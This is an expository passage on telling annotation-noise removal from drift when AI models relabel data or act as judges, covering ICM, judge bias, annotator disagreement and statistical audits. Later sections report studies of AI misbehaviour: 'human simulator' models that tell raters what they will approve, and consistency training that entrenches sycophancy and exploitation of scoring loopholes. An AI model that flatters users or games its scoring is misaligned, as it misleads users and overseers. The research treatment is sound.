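Cleaning the test could account for the whole difference. Suppose the test set has the same mix of pairs as the full data, so that the cleaning reverses 7.1 percent of its labels and removes about 8.2 percent of its pairs. Suppose also that the chatbot trained on the original data already sided with the reward models on every reversed label, and matched the human label on 40 percent of the removed pairs. Its score on the cleaned test would be:

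(72 + 7.1 − 3.3) / (100 − 8.2) ≈ 83 percent

The chatbot would gain 11 points without any further training. Testing both chatbots on both test sets would show how much of the difference came from better training data.

### The assistant that learned without human preference labels

The most ambitious test of ICM also used a reward model as the judge. Wen and colleagues used two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models, one trained on labels from a variant of ICM and the other on production-quality human labels. With each, they trained an assistant over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

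A third reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus and used in Anthropic's production training, scored both assistants' replies to the prompts in RewardBench. The assistant trained without human labels matched the other on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues describe the judge only as "production-grade" and don't say which labels it learned from. The direction of any shared bias depends on that missing information:

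- If the judge learned mainly from the same kind of human labels as the human-supervised reward model, it would tend to favour the human-supervised assistant. ICM's result would then be more impressive than it looks.
- If it learned mainly from labels made by Claude models, it would tend to favour the ICM assistant.
- If its judgement depends heavily on ideas of helpfulness and safety that Claude models acquire in pretraining, it would also tend to favour the ICM assistant, because ICM draws its labels from those ideas.

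All of these influences may well affect the judge. A simple preference for Claude's writing should matter less, because both assistants started from the same pretrained model.

The ICM assistant did best on chat and safety, where preference matters most, and worst on subjects with right answers. This is consistent with a judge that shares ICM's preferences. But Wen and colleagues suggest that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, which would produce the same pattern. Human labels for chat may also have been noisier, in which case ICM's advantage there would be real.

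RewardBench's labels provide a partial check because they don't depend on the Opus judge. The ICM reward model was less accurate on these labels, on average, than the human-supervised one. A less accurate reward model can still train an equally good assistant, but the difference is a reason not to treat the Opus judge's verdict as settled.

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's research blog, describes an earlier version of the experiment with a weaker assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both kinds of evidence favored ICM in that version. The assistant's ICM reward model beat the human-supervised one on RewardBench, and a preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the ICM assistant. That judge also came from Anthropic, and the reward model was trained on pairs of replies that the company had used to train its released models.

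The production experiment therefore shows that an assistant trained on a model's own labels can score as highly on the developer's reward model as one trained on human labels. This result is useful to a developer who already trusts the reward model. The experiment doesn't show that users would rate the two assistants equally, or that the ICM assistant's higher safety score reflects safer behaviour.

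### When a biased judge can still compare two systems fairly

Defenders of judge models can reply that a bias affects a comparison only if it differs between the two systems:

measured gap = true gap + (bias towards A − bias towards B)

If a judge adds 6 points to both scores, both are too high, but the gap between them is still correct. Equal inflation is most plausible when two students start from the same pretrained model, learn from the same labeller and make similar mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues' findings partly support this argument, since most of the apparent self-preference applied equally to other models' wrong answers.

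The bias is unlikely to cancel out when one student learns from labels made by models related to the judge and the other learns from human labels. It may also fail to cancel out when two students differ only in the filter, if the filter keeps labels that the judge rates highly, as in the reward-margin experiment by Lin and colleagues.

The judge's accuracy also affects the comparison. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that this overrated models less accurate than the judge and underrated more accurate ones. A shared error therefore doesn't always favor the newer model. This kind of judge can make a real improvement look smaller than it is, or miss it, even if the judge has no connection with either system.

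Another defence is that independent criteria sometimes support the judge. Li and colleagues report that rankings on Arena-Hard, a test scored by a judge model, correlate at 0.967 with rankings from people's votes on difficult prompts. This is good evidence that the judge can tell strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can order two similar models correctly, because a small bias can change their order without much effect on the overall correlation. On another leaderboard, judged by GPT-4, three models trained on GPT-4's outputs ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than in people's votes.

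Confirmation on one kind of task also doesn't carry over to other kinds. For example, ICM's good results on identifying bloggers' gender and predicting annotators' choices don't test the Opus reward model that scored the production assistants.

Researchers can also use human labels to measure a judge's favouritism and correct for it. Li and colleagues collected pairs of replies in which one reply came from a model related to GPT-4, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's. GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Such a correction still needs some trusted labels, and a judge model can reduce the number needed only by a limited amount.

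## What counts as error when the label is a value judgement

Trusted labels can correct a judge model only if it is clear what they should record. This is clear for a chess puzzle, but people can read a chatbot request carefully, understand it fully and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Nobody can say which answer is an error until the people commissioning the labels decide whose judgement they want.

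### Four candidates for the intended target

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They disagreed about a request for the objects that the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Suppose an annotator takes this for a research question and labels it "not harmful", while a model trained on filtered labels classifies it and similar requests as "harmful". The table gives four possible targets, with an invented finding for each.

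| Intended target | Invented finding | The model's label is |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's considered view | She reads the request again and stands by her label | Drift |
| A written guideline | The rule covers any request about means of self-harm, whatever its purpose | A correction |
| The view of an affected group | Most people with a history of self-harm want chatbots to answer such questions | Drift |
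| What people would endorse on reflection | After studying how people use such lists, most would want the request flagged | A correction |

A different choice of target could have reversed each finding. The model's label is the same in every row, and only the target determines whether that label counts as a correction or as drift.

Using the annotators' own considered views suits researchers who want to know how opinion is divided. Li and colleagues told people to rate by their own values, so ratings of 20 and 80 for the same request could both be correct records of the raters' views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this the descriptive approach in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They warn that a representative picture takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, and most datasets have far fewer. A majority vote also discards the minority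 views this approach is meant to capture.

A written guideline gives everyone the same standard, which a company needs if its moderation model is to apply its policy. Outsiders can also read the guideline and object to it. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement was 0.20 in the group that gave their personal view, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Carelessness would have lowered agreement in all three groups, so most of the disagreement in the first two probably came from different standards.

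High agreement among annotators shows that they can apply a rule, but the rule may still be bad. Röttger and colleagues add that guidelines can't cover every case, and that their writers may ignore minority beliefs unless they involve people who hold those beliefs.

Members of an affected group may recognise harm that others miss, or see that something others consider harmful is harmless. Röttger and colleagues cite a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at women journalists, and research showing that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most annotators share that tendency, gold labels set by majority vote will reflect it.

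But it isn't always clear who is affected. A strict filter for self-harm content affects people at risk of copying what they read, and also people who want to discuss their own past. Members of a group disagree with each other too. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity rated requests as more harmful on average, but demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings. (Most of the variation came from differences between the requests, which limits how much traits could explain.)

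The judgements people would endorse on reflection are perhaps closest to what a developer hopes a model will learn, because they leave out the effects of tiredness, haste and quirks of wording. They are also the hardest target to observe. A researcher can give people more time and information, but the result may depend on which information they get. The target is easy to abuse too, since a developer can defend almost any departure from human labels by claiming that people would agree if they thought harder.

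### Letting annotators reject their own labels

When annotators follow a guideline, any disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it is unclear. When the labels are meant to record annotators' own views, some disagreements are mistakes and others are differences of opinion that the labels should keep. One way to tell them apart is to ask the annotators.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* with the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues later reanalysed. The four annotators explained their labels and later judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation, and as legitimate variation if at least one of them stood by theirs.

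By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels on the 500 pairs were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, but still left an average of 1.5 different labels per pair. The annotators would therefore stand by many of their conflicting labels.

Annotators sometimes judge their own labels differently than their colleagues do. In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction and later rejected her own explanation, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the label as an error because they rely on the judgement of the annotator who assigned it.

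This method catches slips but not misconceptions, because annotators who hold a misconception will stand by it. Reading other people's explanations may also persuade an annotator to abandon a sound label. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But with value judgements, annotators might reject fewer of their own labels, since a sincere reason usually still makes sense to the person who gave it.

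Weber-Genzel and colleagues also used the dataset to test automatic filters, having several methods rank the 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors. The best method based on a classifier's predictions during training, which works much like the loss-based filters described earlier, put only 24 errors in its top 100, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Dropping those 100 labels would remove about three legitimate labels for every error. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, put 46 errors in its top 100, and ranking by the other annotators' verdicts put 47 there.

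### Keeping differences between groups

Most datasets have no explanations, but some record the annotators' backgrounds. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses this information to extend Dawid and Skene's approach, so that each item has a separate true label for each group of annotators rather than a single one. It assumes that annotators give their own group's true label whenever they are trying, and otherwise follow a personal habit, such as picking at random.

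Suppose each annotator tries 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of two labels at random. Any label then matches the group's true label with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. Four people from a majority group call a comment "not offensive", and one person from a minority group calls it "offensive". If there is a single true label, the odds are:

"not offensive" : "offensive" = (0.9⁴ × 0.1) : (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 729 : 1

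The minority annotator's label looks like a mistake. If that person's labels often look like mistakes, a method of this kind will rate them as unreliable. NUTMEG analyzes the minority group separately and estimates a 90 percent probability that the group's true label is "offensive".

With NUTMEG, a single careless label can look like the view of a whole group. In simulations where Ivey and colleagues knew the truth, it overestimated disagreement between groups when disagreement was rare. Its estimates of annotators' reliability still had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one truth. When the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92 percent accuracy, but when it made up 10 percent, even 15 labels per item were too few to match that.

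Ivey and colleagues then trained models on real ratings and tested how well the models predicted the spread of opinion among new annotators in each group. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels did better on politeness than those trained on raw labels, majority votes or a single estimated truth. They found no significant difference on offensiveness, and they think this is because opinions on it didn't vary systematically between the groups they used.

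NUTMEG treats all disagreement within a group as noise. If the groups are men and women, and two women sincerely disagree about whether swearing is offensive, it has to treat one of their labels as noise. This matters because traits explained little of the variation in PluriHarms, so much of the disagreement may be within groups. NUTMEG also records any mistake that a whole group shares as the group's true label.

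### When people contradict themselves

Self-contradiction is good evidence of noise when nothing relevant has changed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in which someone gave identical material ratings at least 15 points apart. In one, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to justify by any considered view. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct while answering, which depend on what comes to mind. One person rated a chatbot's refusal to take sides on whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

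When the label is a value judgement, the annotator may have no settled view to serve as the target. Averaging many ratings would still produce a precise number, and a model could learn to predict it.

Inconsistency is weaker evidence of noise when the question is difficult. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks and saw six of the cases repeatedly. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when they found the case harder, took more factors into account or spent longer deciding.

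A filter for self-consistency would therefore tend to remove thoughtful people and difficult cases. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more children would pass. Dropping people whose choices are unstable would also raise the model's average score without improving any prediction. One type of model, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

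People can also change their minds for good reasons. Many participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues say this could be mental fatigue, which would make the earlier answers better evidence of people's values. It could also mean people had worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better evidence. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

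Consistent labels can still be invalid. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", can pass every consistency check. Labels written by a language model may pass more easily than a person's. In Shvets's comparison of Sumerian myth readings, the expert's repeated labels agreed at only 0.17 to 0.29 on a chance-corrected scale. The models' repeated labels agreed at 0.50 to 0.85, though they were made closer together in time.

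### What removing inconsistent annotators changed

Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to study the effect of filtering out the least consistent annotators. They report that filtering flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of requests and shifted the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100.

Their appendix suggests that both figures overstate the effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request, classed the request as harmful or not by whether most ratings were above or below 50, and compared the results with those from all annotators. Using only the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3 percent. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11, or 7.3 percent. These percentages add up to about the reported 18.6 percent. The 13 points are also the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less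 consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Dropping a random half would flip some verdicts too, because many requests are borderline.

It also matters how they measured consistency. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so they used this ratio:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within one theme / variance expected for the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

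The themes are topics such as self-harm or privacy. Someone who rates every request about self-harm as 90 has a ratio near 0 for that theme. The ratio is near 1 for someone who clicks at random, but also for a careful person who ignores the topic and judges each request by how much practical help it asks for. This is a particular problem for PluriHarms, where one theme can include both mild and serious requests because Li and colleagues had a language model write them at 11 levels of severity.

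The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is not just symmetric noise. However, carelessness alone can lower ratings. Random clicks average 50. If attentive people average 70, someone who clicks at random on half of the requests will average about 60, and removing that person would remove noise.

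The less consistent half may instead contain more people who sincerely consider fewer requests harmful. They might think that a request's purpose or detail matters more than its topic. Removing them would leave a stricter group whose values define "harmful". Changing the label on the self-harm request to "harmful" would be a correction if the filter had removed careless people, but drift if it had removed people who considered the academic purpose and found the request acceptable.

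The two explanations imply different ratings for mild and serious requests. Random clicking raises low ratings and lowers high ones, pulling both towards 50, while a lenient outlook lowers ratings throughout. The overall average can't distinguish the two explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably doesn't exclude an easily identified group, but it could still exclude a point of view shared by people from many groups. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

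### Matching human labels on moral questions

If human moral labels are unreliable, a developer might prefer labels from a model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested this using Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels a model can predict from one another. The tests used four open models and two collections of moral judgements, Norm Bank and ETHICS. Norm Bank contains statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and ETHICS covers commonsense morality, duty, justice and utilitarian comparisons.

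ICM's labels matched at least 81 percent of the human labels on Norm Bank with every model. On ETHICS, results varied by subject. With Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 67 to 96 percent on commonsense morality but only from 49 to 60 percent on the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. On Norm Bank, training on ICM's labels did slightly better than training on human labels for three of the four models. But the labels were not the only difference, because the models trained on human labels started as chat assistants and the others started as plain pretrained models.

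The answer keys are ordinary people's judgements. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of participants' views, not a moral standard. For ETHICS, people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom labelled short scenarios, and the creators discarded the ambiguous ones. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict what these people would say about cases on which they mostly agree. That is useful if the target is widely shared opinion. We can infer little from it about contested cases, where the four candidates are most likely to conflict. Like ICM's result on Alpaca, it also can't show that the model's judgement is better than the annotators'. And it doesn't guarantee anything about values that aren't already salient to the model, as the failed test with sun poems showed.

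Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They gave models 8,094 statements about human rights, each naming one of 213 groups, and counted how often a model failed to affirm the group's rights. The rate was 12.0 percent for pretrained models, 9.9 percent for chat models and 4.1 percent with ICM.

Some of these failures may not be bias. One statement says that a group, such as people from North Korea, has the right to leave any country, including its own. If a model interprets this as a claim about current practice, "false" is a reasonable answer. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said what rights people should have, which suggests that the wording caused part of the problem. ICM's lower error rate may also partly reflect its tendency to favour uniform answers, which here means the same answer for every group.

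A further experiment compared two assistants, one trained with a reward model based on ICM labels and the other with a reward model based on human labels. The ICM reward model was slightly less accurate on held-out human judgements, yet its assistant won 71.7 percent of the comparisons. The paper doesn't identify the judge, so this result is as hard to interpret as the earlier comparison of Claude assistants.

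### Models that learn what raters will approve

Alignment researchers use the term "human simulator" for a model that predicts what people will believe or approve instead of reporting what is true. Suppose a model answers medical questions and doctors rate the answers. An honest model and a human simulator behave alike when the doctors can recognise a correct answer, but when the doctors are mistaken, the simulator repeats their mistake and gets a higher rating than the honest model. In those cases, predicting the ratings better makes a model less truthful.

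A model that learns to simulate its human annotators has clearly drifted on factual questions, but for value judgements it depends on the target. A perfect simulator is the right model if the developer wants to know what annotators think, but it may be badly wrong if the developer wants to know what would benefit people or what they would endorse on reflection. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting at the time instead of what helps them in the long run.

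Filtering can make this worse. Suppose that some pairs of replies offer a choice between comfort and useful advice, and that each of three raters independently prefers comfort 75 percent of the time. A filter keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. The comforting reply wins in this share of the remaining pairs:

0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.25³) ≈ 96 percent

The filtered labels are much less noisy, and a model trained on them will predict the majority's preference with more confidence. But if the target was the patients' long-term benefit, the filter has removed most of the labels that reflected it. This is another case of a student model inheriting its supervisor's systematic bias.

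### Consistency training that strengthens a fault

A model can also drift when its training labels come from its own outputs. Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers across samples, wordings or formats, usually without human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested how this training affects a model that already has a fault.

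They first trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, which gave them 108 faulty models. Then they applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs. In one kind, the model writes three answers to each prompt and trains on the one it gives the highest average probability. In another, it drafts an answer, revises it and trains on the revision. Finally, they measured whether the fault had become more or less common.

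| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training, such as on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on misleading shortcuts in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong | 25% |

To create sycophancy, Africa and Mani used arithmetic problems in which the user proposes an answer. In the training examples, the proposed answers were all correct and the model confirmed them. The test used wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. Sycophancy became less common in only a quarter of the 174 sycophancy runs. One method, which trains the model to have similar internal activations whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue, raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. It reduced loophole exploitation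 by 55.2 points.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a stable behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while attempts to exploit loopholes varied widely. Training a model to agree with itself should strengthen sycophancy and disrupt loophole exploitation.

A control experiment supports part of this explanation. When the researchers trained models on a single answer per prompt, with no selection or revision, sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points). It rose by 4.2 points when the model selected its most probable answer and by 7.8 when it revised its drafts. However, in the cases they examined, answers that the selection methods scored highly were only slightly more or less likely to be faulty than the others. The researchers think the overall change in the style and content of the training answers may matter more than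 selection, but they have not established the full cause.

The effect also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in plain pretrained Llama models but hardly changed in versions that had already learned to follow instructions (−0.2 points). Earlier studies had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy, but they started with models that usually gave honest answers to neutral prompts. The faults here were also artificial, so the size of the effect in a commercial model could be quite different.

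ICM wasn't among the seven methods, but it also favours labels that fit with a model's other outputs, so it could preserve a habit of agreeing with the user in the same way.

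## Tests that separate noise removal from drift

Consistency doesn't show whether a model has drifted. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data may not reveal whether a student has improved on its supervisor, so researchers need a small set of trusted labels, made carefully enough to check the others against.

### Two worlds with identical data

In their example, every item has three features, u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. A supervisor labels each item 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z, which is the supervisor's label without v.

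The researcher can't see the target, which differs between two possible worlds. The features are independent and have mean zero, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor minus target | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student minus target | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
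| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The items, the labels and the student are the same in worlds A and B. In world A, the supervisor uses v correctly, so the student loses useful information by ignoring it. In world B, the supervisor uses v in the wrong direction, so ignoring it removes part of the error.

Suppose a researcher's rule declares an improvement with probability p. The rule is wrong with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B, so in one of them it must be wrong at least half the time. Collecting more unlabelled items doesn't change this. But if A and B are the only possibilities, one accurate label is enough to distinguish them, because an item with u = v = 1 has a target of 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B.

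Knowing how accurate the supervisor is may not help either. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the researcher knows that the supervisor's squared error is 5 in both worlds, but training lowers the error to 4.8 in one and raises it to 7.5 in the other.

Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because comparing them removes the target from the calculation:

label 1 − label 2 = (target + error 1) − (target + error 2) = error 1 − error 2

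Any error that supervisors share cancels out when their labels are compared. If three annotators score a complaint 45, 50 and 55, the differences between their scores are the same whether the intended score is 50 or 60. Li and Cai show that the shared error also affects how much weight each supervisor should get, so comparing the labels may not be enough to find the best way to combine them.

The cancellation does not depend on squared error or a linear student, although the figures in these examples do. Extra assumptions, such as knowledge of each supervisor's exact training rule, can narrow the possibilities, but Li and Cai point out that unlabelled data cannot confirm those assumptions.

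### What each explanation predicts

The controls in the chess and Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) experiments, such as restoring official answers or matching the amount of noise, help show why one set of labels trains a better model. To tell whether the model is closer to the intended target, a researcher has to look at the items where it disagrees with the human labels.

| Check | If the model removed annotator noise | If the model drifted |
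|---|---|---|
| Where do the departures fall? | Scattered, much like annotators' disagreements with each other | Clustered in certain topics or groups, often in one direction |
| Do annotators accept the model's label on a second look? | Usually | Seldom |
| Does the gain survive an unrelated judge? | Yes | It shrinks or disappears if the first judge shared the drift |
| Does the model's lead grow with more annotators per item? | Yes | No, it shrinks or reverses |

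The first check needs a second annotator as a baseline, because labeling mistakes aren't spread evenly. Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous items attract more of them. If the second annotator disagrees with the first on 10 percent of comments about religion and 10 percent about sport, while the model disagrees with the first on 30 percent about religion and 5 percent about sport, something other than random error is affecting the comments about religion. The clustering identifies which comments to examine, but it can't show whether the model drifted on them or corrected a misconception that both annotators share.

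When annotators review an item a second time, they should see their original label and the model's in random order, without being told which is theirs. Some people will accept any plausible alternative, so the researcher should mix in some deliberately wrong ones. If annotators accept 70 percent of the model's labels and 65 percent of the wrong ones, their acceptance is very weak evidence that the model's labels are correct.

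An unrelated judge is hard to find, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Researchers sometimes try to correct a judge's known bias instead, but this can also go wrong. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted judges for their preference for longer text. This helped on a test whose human gold labels did not favour length. On a set of summaries where length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores, the adjustment made it harder to pick out the best summaries. On another test, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers and rewarded detail, the method found 52 percent of the top two answers, down from 58 percent. Only trusted labels can show whether a preference for length is a bias or part of the target.

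The fourth check is to collect more labels for the disputed items. Suppose each annotator is right 80 percent of the time and makes independent mistakes, and that 70 percent of the disputes come from a slip by the original annotator. One new annotator sides with the model on 62 percent of the disputes and against it on 38 percent, which gives the model a lead of 24 points. The lead grows to 35 points if five new annotators vote, and to 40 with unlimited votes. If only 40 percent of the disputes come from slips, the model trails by 12 points with one new annotator, 18 with five and 20 with unlimited votes.

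A lead can grow overall even when there is drift in one topic, so the researcher should repeat the calculation for each topic. Some disputes will also stay unresolved however many people vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) treats the spread of human labels on an item as the prediction target, because variation among people is not always noise.

### A worked audit

Expert review can measure the gain directly, if the experts see some agreed items as well as disputed ones. Suppose a model and an annotator each label 2,000 comments as hateful or not, and they disagree on 300. Experts who don't know the source of either label review a random 100 of the disputed comments and a random 100 of the other 1,700.

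- On the disputed comments, the model is right on 55 and the annotator on 35, and 10 have no settled answer.
- On the agreed comments, the shared label is wrong on 4.

Disputed comments make up 15 percent of the total and agreed ones 85 percent, so each sample gets that weight:

model's accuracy = 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.55 ≈ 89.9%

annotator's accuracy = 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 86.9%

The agreed comments contribute equally to both, so the gap comes only from the disputes:

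gap = 0.15 × (0.55 − 0.35) = 3.0 points

To find the margin of error, score each reviewed dispute +1 if the model is right, −1 if the annotator is right and 0 if it is unsettled. The average score is 0.20 and the average squared score is 0.90, so the variance is 0.90 − 0.20² = 0.86. The 95 percent margin is:

0.15 × 1.96 × √(0.86 / 100) ≈ 2.7 points

The model is therefore ahead by between 0.3 and 5.7 points. This range assumes the 100 disputes were sampled from a very large number of disputes. If the conclusion covers only these 2,000 comments, the margin of error falls to about 2.2 points, because the experts have already reviewed a third of the disputes.

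The individual accuracies are less certain than the gap, and the model's has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the agreed comments, where finding 4 wrong labels in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 1 to 10 percent. Without this second sample, the model's accuracy would have appeared to be 93.3 percent because of a form of the bias that medical researchers know from discrepant analysis.

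If all ten unsettled comments went to the annotator, the gap would halve to 1.5 points.

### Why clusters change the verdict

The calculation treats the model's 55 wins as 55 separate pieces of evidence. That is reasonable if the wins come from unrelated mistakes, such as the annotator misreading a comment about football or clicking the wrong button. But suppose 30 of them involve slurs that members of a group use about themselves. The annotator marked these as hateful, the model did not, and the experts agreed with the model.

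| Reviewed disputes | Model right | Annotator right | Unsettled | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | 30 | 0 | 0 | +4.5 points |
| Everything else | 25 | 35 | 10 | −1.5 points |
| All | 55 | 35 | 10 | +3.0 points |

If such slurs appear in 5 percent of the comments, random errors would put about 3 of them among the 55. Finding 30 means the model is applying a different rule from the annotator. On everything else the model does slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance, so the audit provides no evidence that the model removed more random errors than it introduced.

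The model's whole lead now depends on whether the intended target counts reclaimed slurs as hateful. If the experts are right that it doesn't, the model has corrected a systematic error, which is a real improvement but not noise removal. If the company's guideline counts every use of a slur as hateful, all 30 verdicts reverse. The annotator is then right on 65 of the disputes and the model on 25, which makes the model 6 points worse. The 2.7-point margin of error doesn't cover this possibility, because it reflects only chance in the choice of comments.

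A random sample can easily miss a small topic. If only three of the 300 disputes concern a topic, a random 100 will include none of them about 29 percent of the time. Li and Cai's analysis of trusted labels drawn at random includes the same problem, and the potential loss is greatest when a topic is rare but the errors in it are large. One remedy is to review a larger share of the disputes from small topics, then give each of those disputes less weight in the total.

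Checking many topics also takes more trusted labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to answer between 2 and 256 questions about which student had improved, when all the questions depended on the same missing information. When each depended on different information, the number needed rose from 175 to 749.

### Stretching trusted labels with a judge model

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers look for ways to combine a few of them with many cheap verdicts from a judge model. The best-known method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It uses the trusted labels to measure the judge's bias and then subtracts that bias:

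estimate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average − experts' average on the trusted set)

Suppose a judge marks 85 percent of 10,000 answers as correct. The judge and the experts then both mark another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source. The judge marks 168 of these as correct, or 84 percent, and the experts mark 158 as correct, or 79 percent. The judge's rate is 5 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 85 − 5 = 80 percent.

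The 95 percent margin depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary, where n is the number of trusted labels and N the size of the large set:

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − experts) / n + variance of judge / N)

If the judge wrongly accepted 16 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 6, the margin is 4.6 points. With the 200 expert labels alone, the margin would be 5.6 points, and the researcher would need about 300 expert labels to match the combined method. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this method by choosing the best weight for the judge's verdicts, so a poor judge does little harm. In this example the weight is about 0.7, and the result is as precise as using about 340 expert labels alone.

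A judge that agrees with the experts on 89 percent of answers saves the researcher fewer than half of the labels, because the saving depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', which is 0.42 here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which it found makes a set of human labels as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many trusted labels to collect, and warns that researchers who count the judge's verdicts as trusted labels will collect too few.

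The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, so it remains valid when several judges share an error. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method that lets researchers check the results repeatedly as human labels come in. In simulations, it stayed valid even when every judge's verdicts favored the wrong answer on the same set of about 8 percent of items. It stays valid because the human-checked items are chosen at random, and worse judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

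*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a human-labelled sample to measure how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, then uses those rates to correct the judge's overall score. The rates may vary between topics, and this can bias the result, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for separate rates in different parts of the data.

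### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on all such corrections. For right-or-wrong scoring with randomly chosen trusted labels, no unbiased method can make those labels go further than this factor, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

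The paper then shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 percent of the time. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 of the model's mistakes, and its 10 errors are all false alarms. Only half of the 20 answers it flags are then wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the judge instead misses 5 mistakes and raises 5 false alarms, the factor is only about 1.25.

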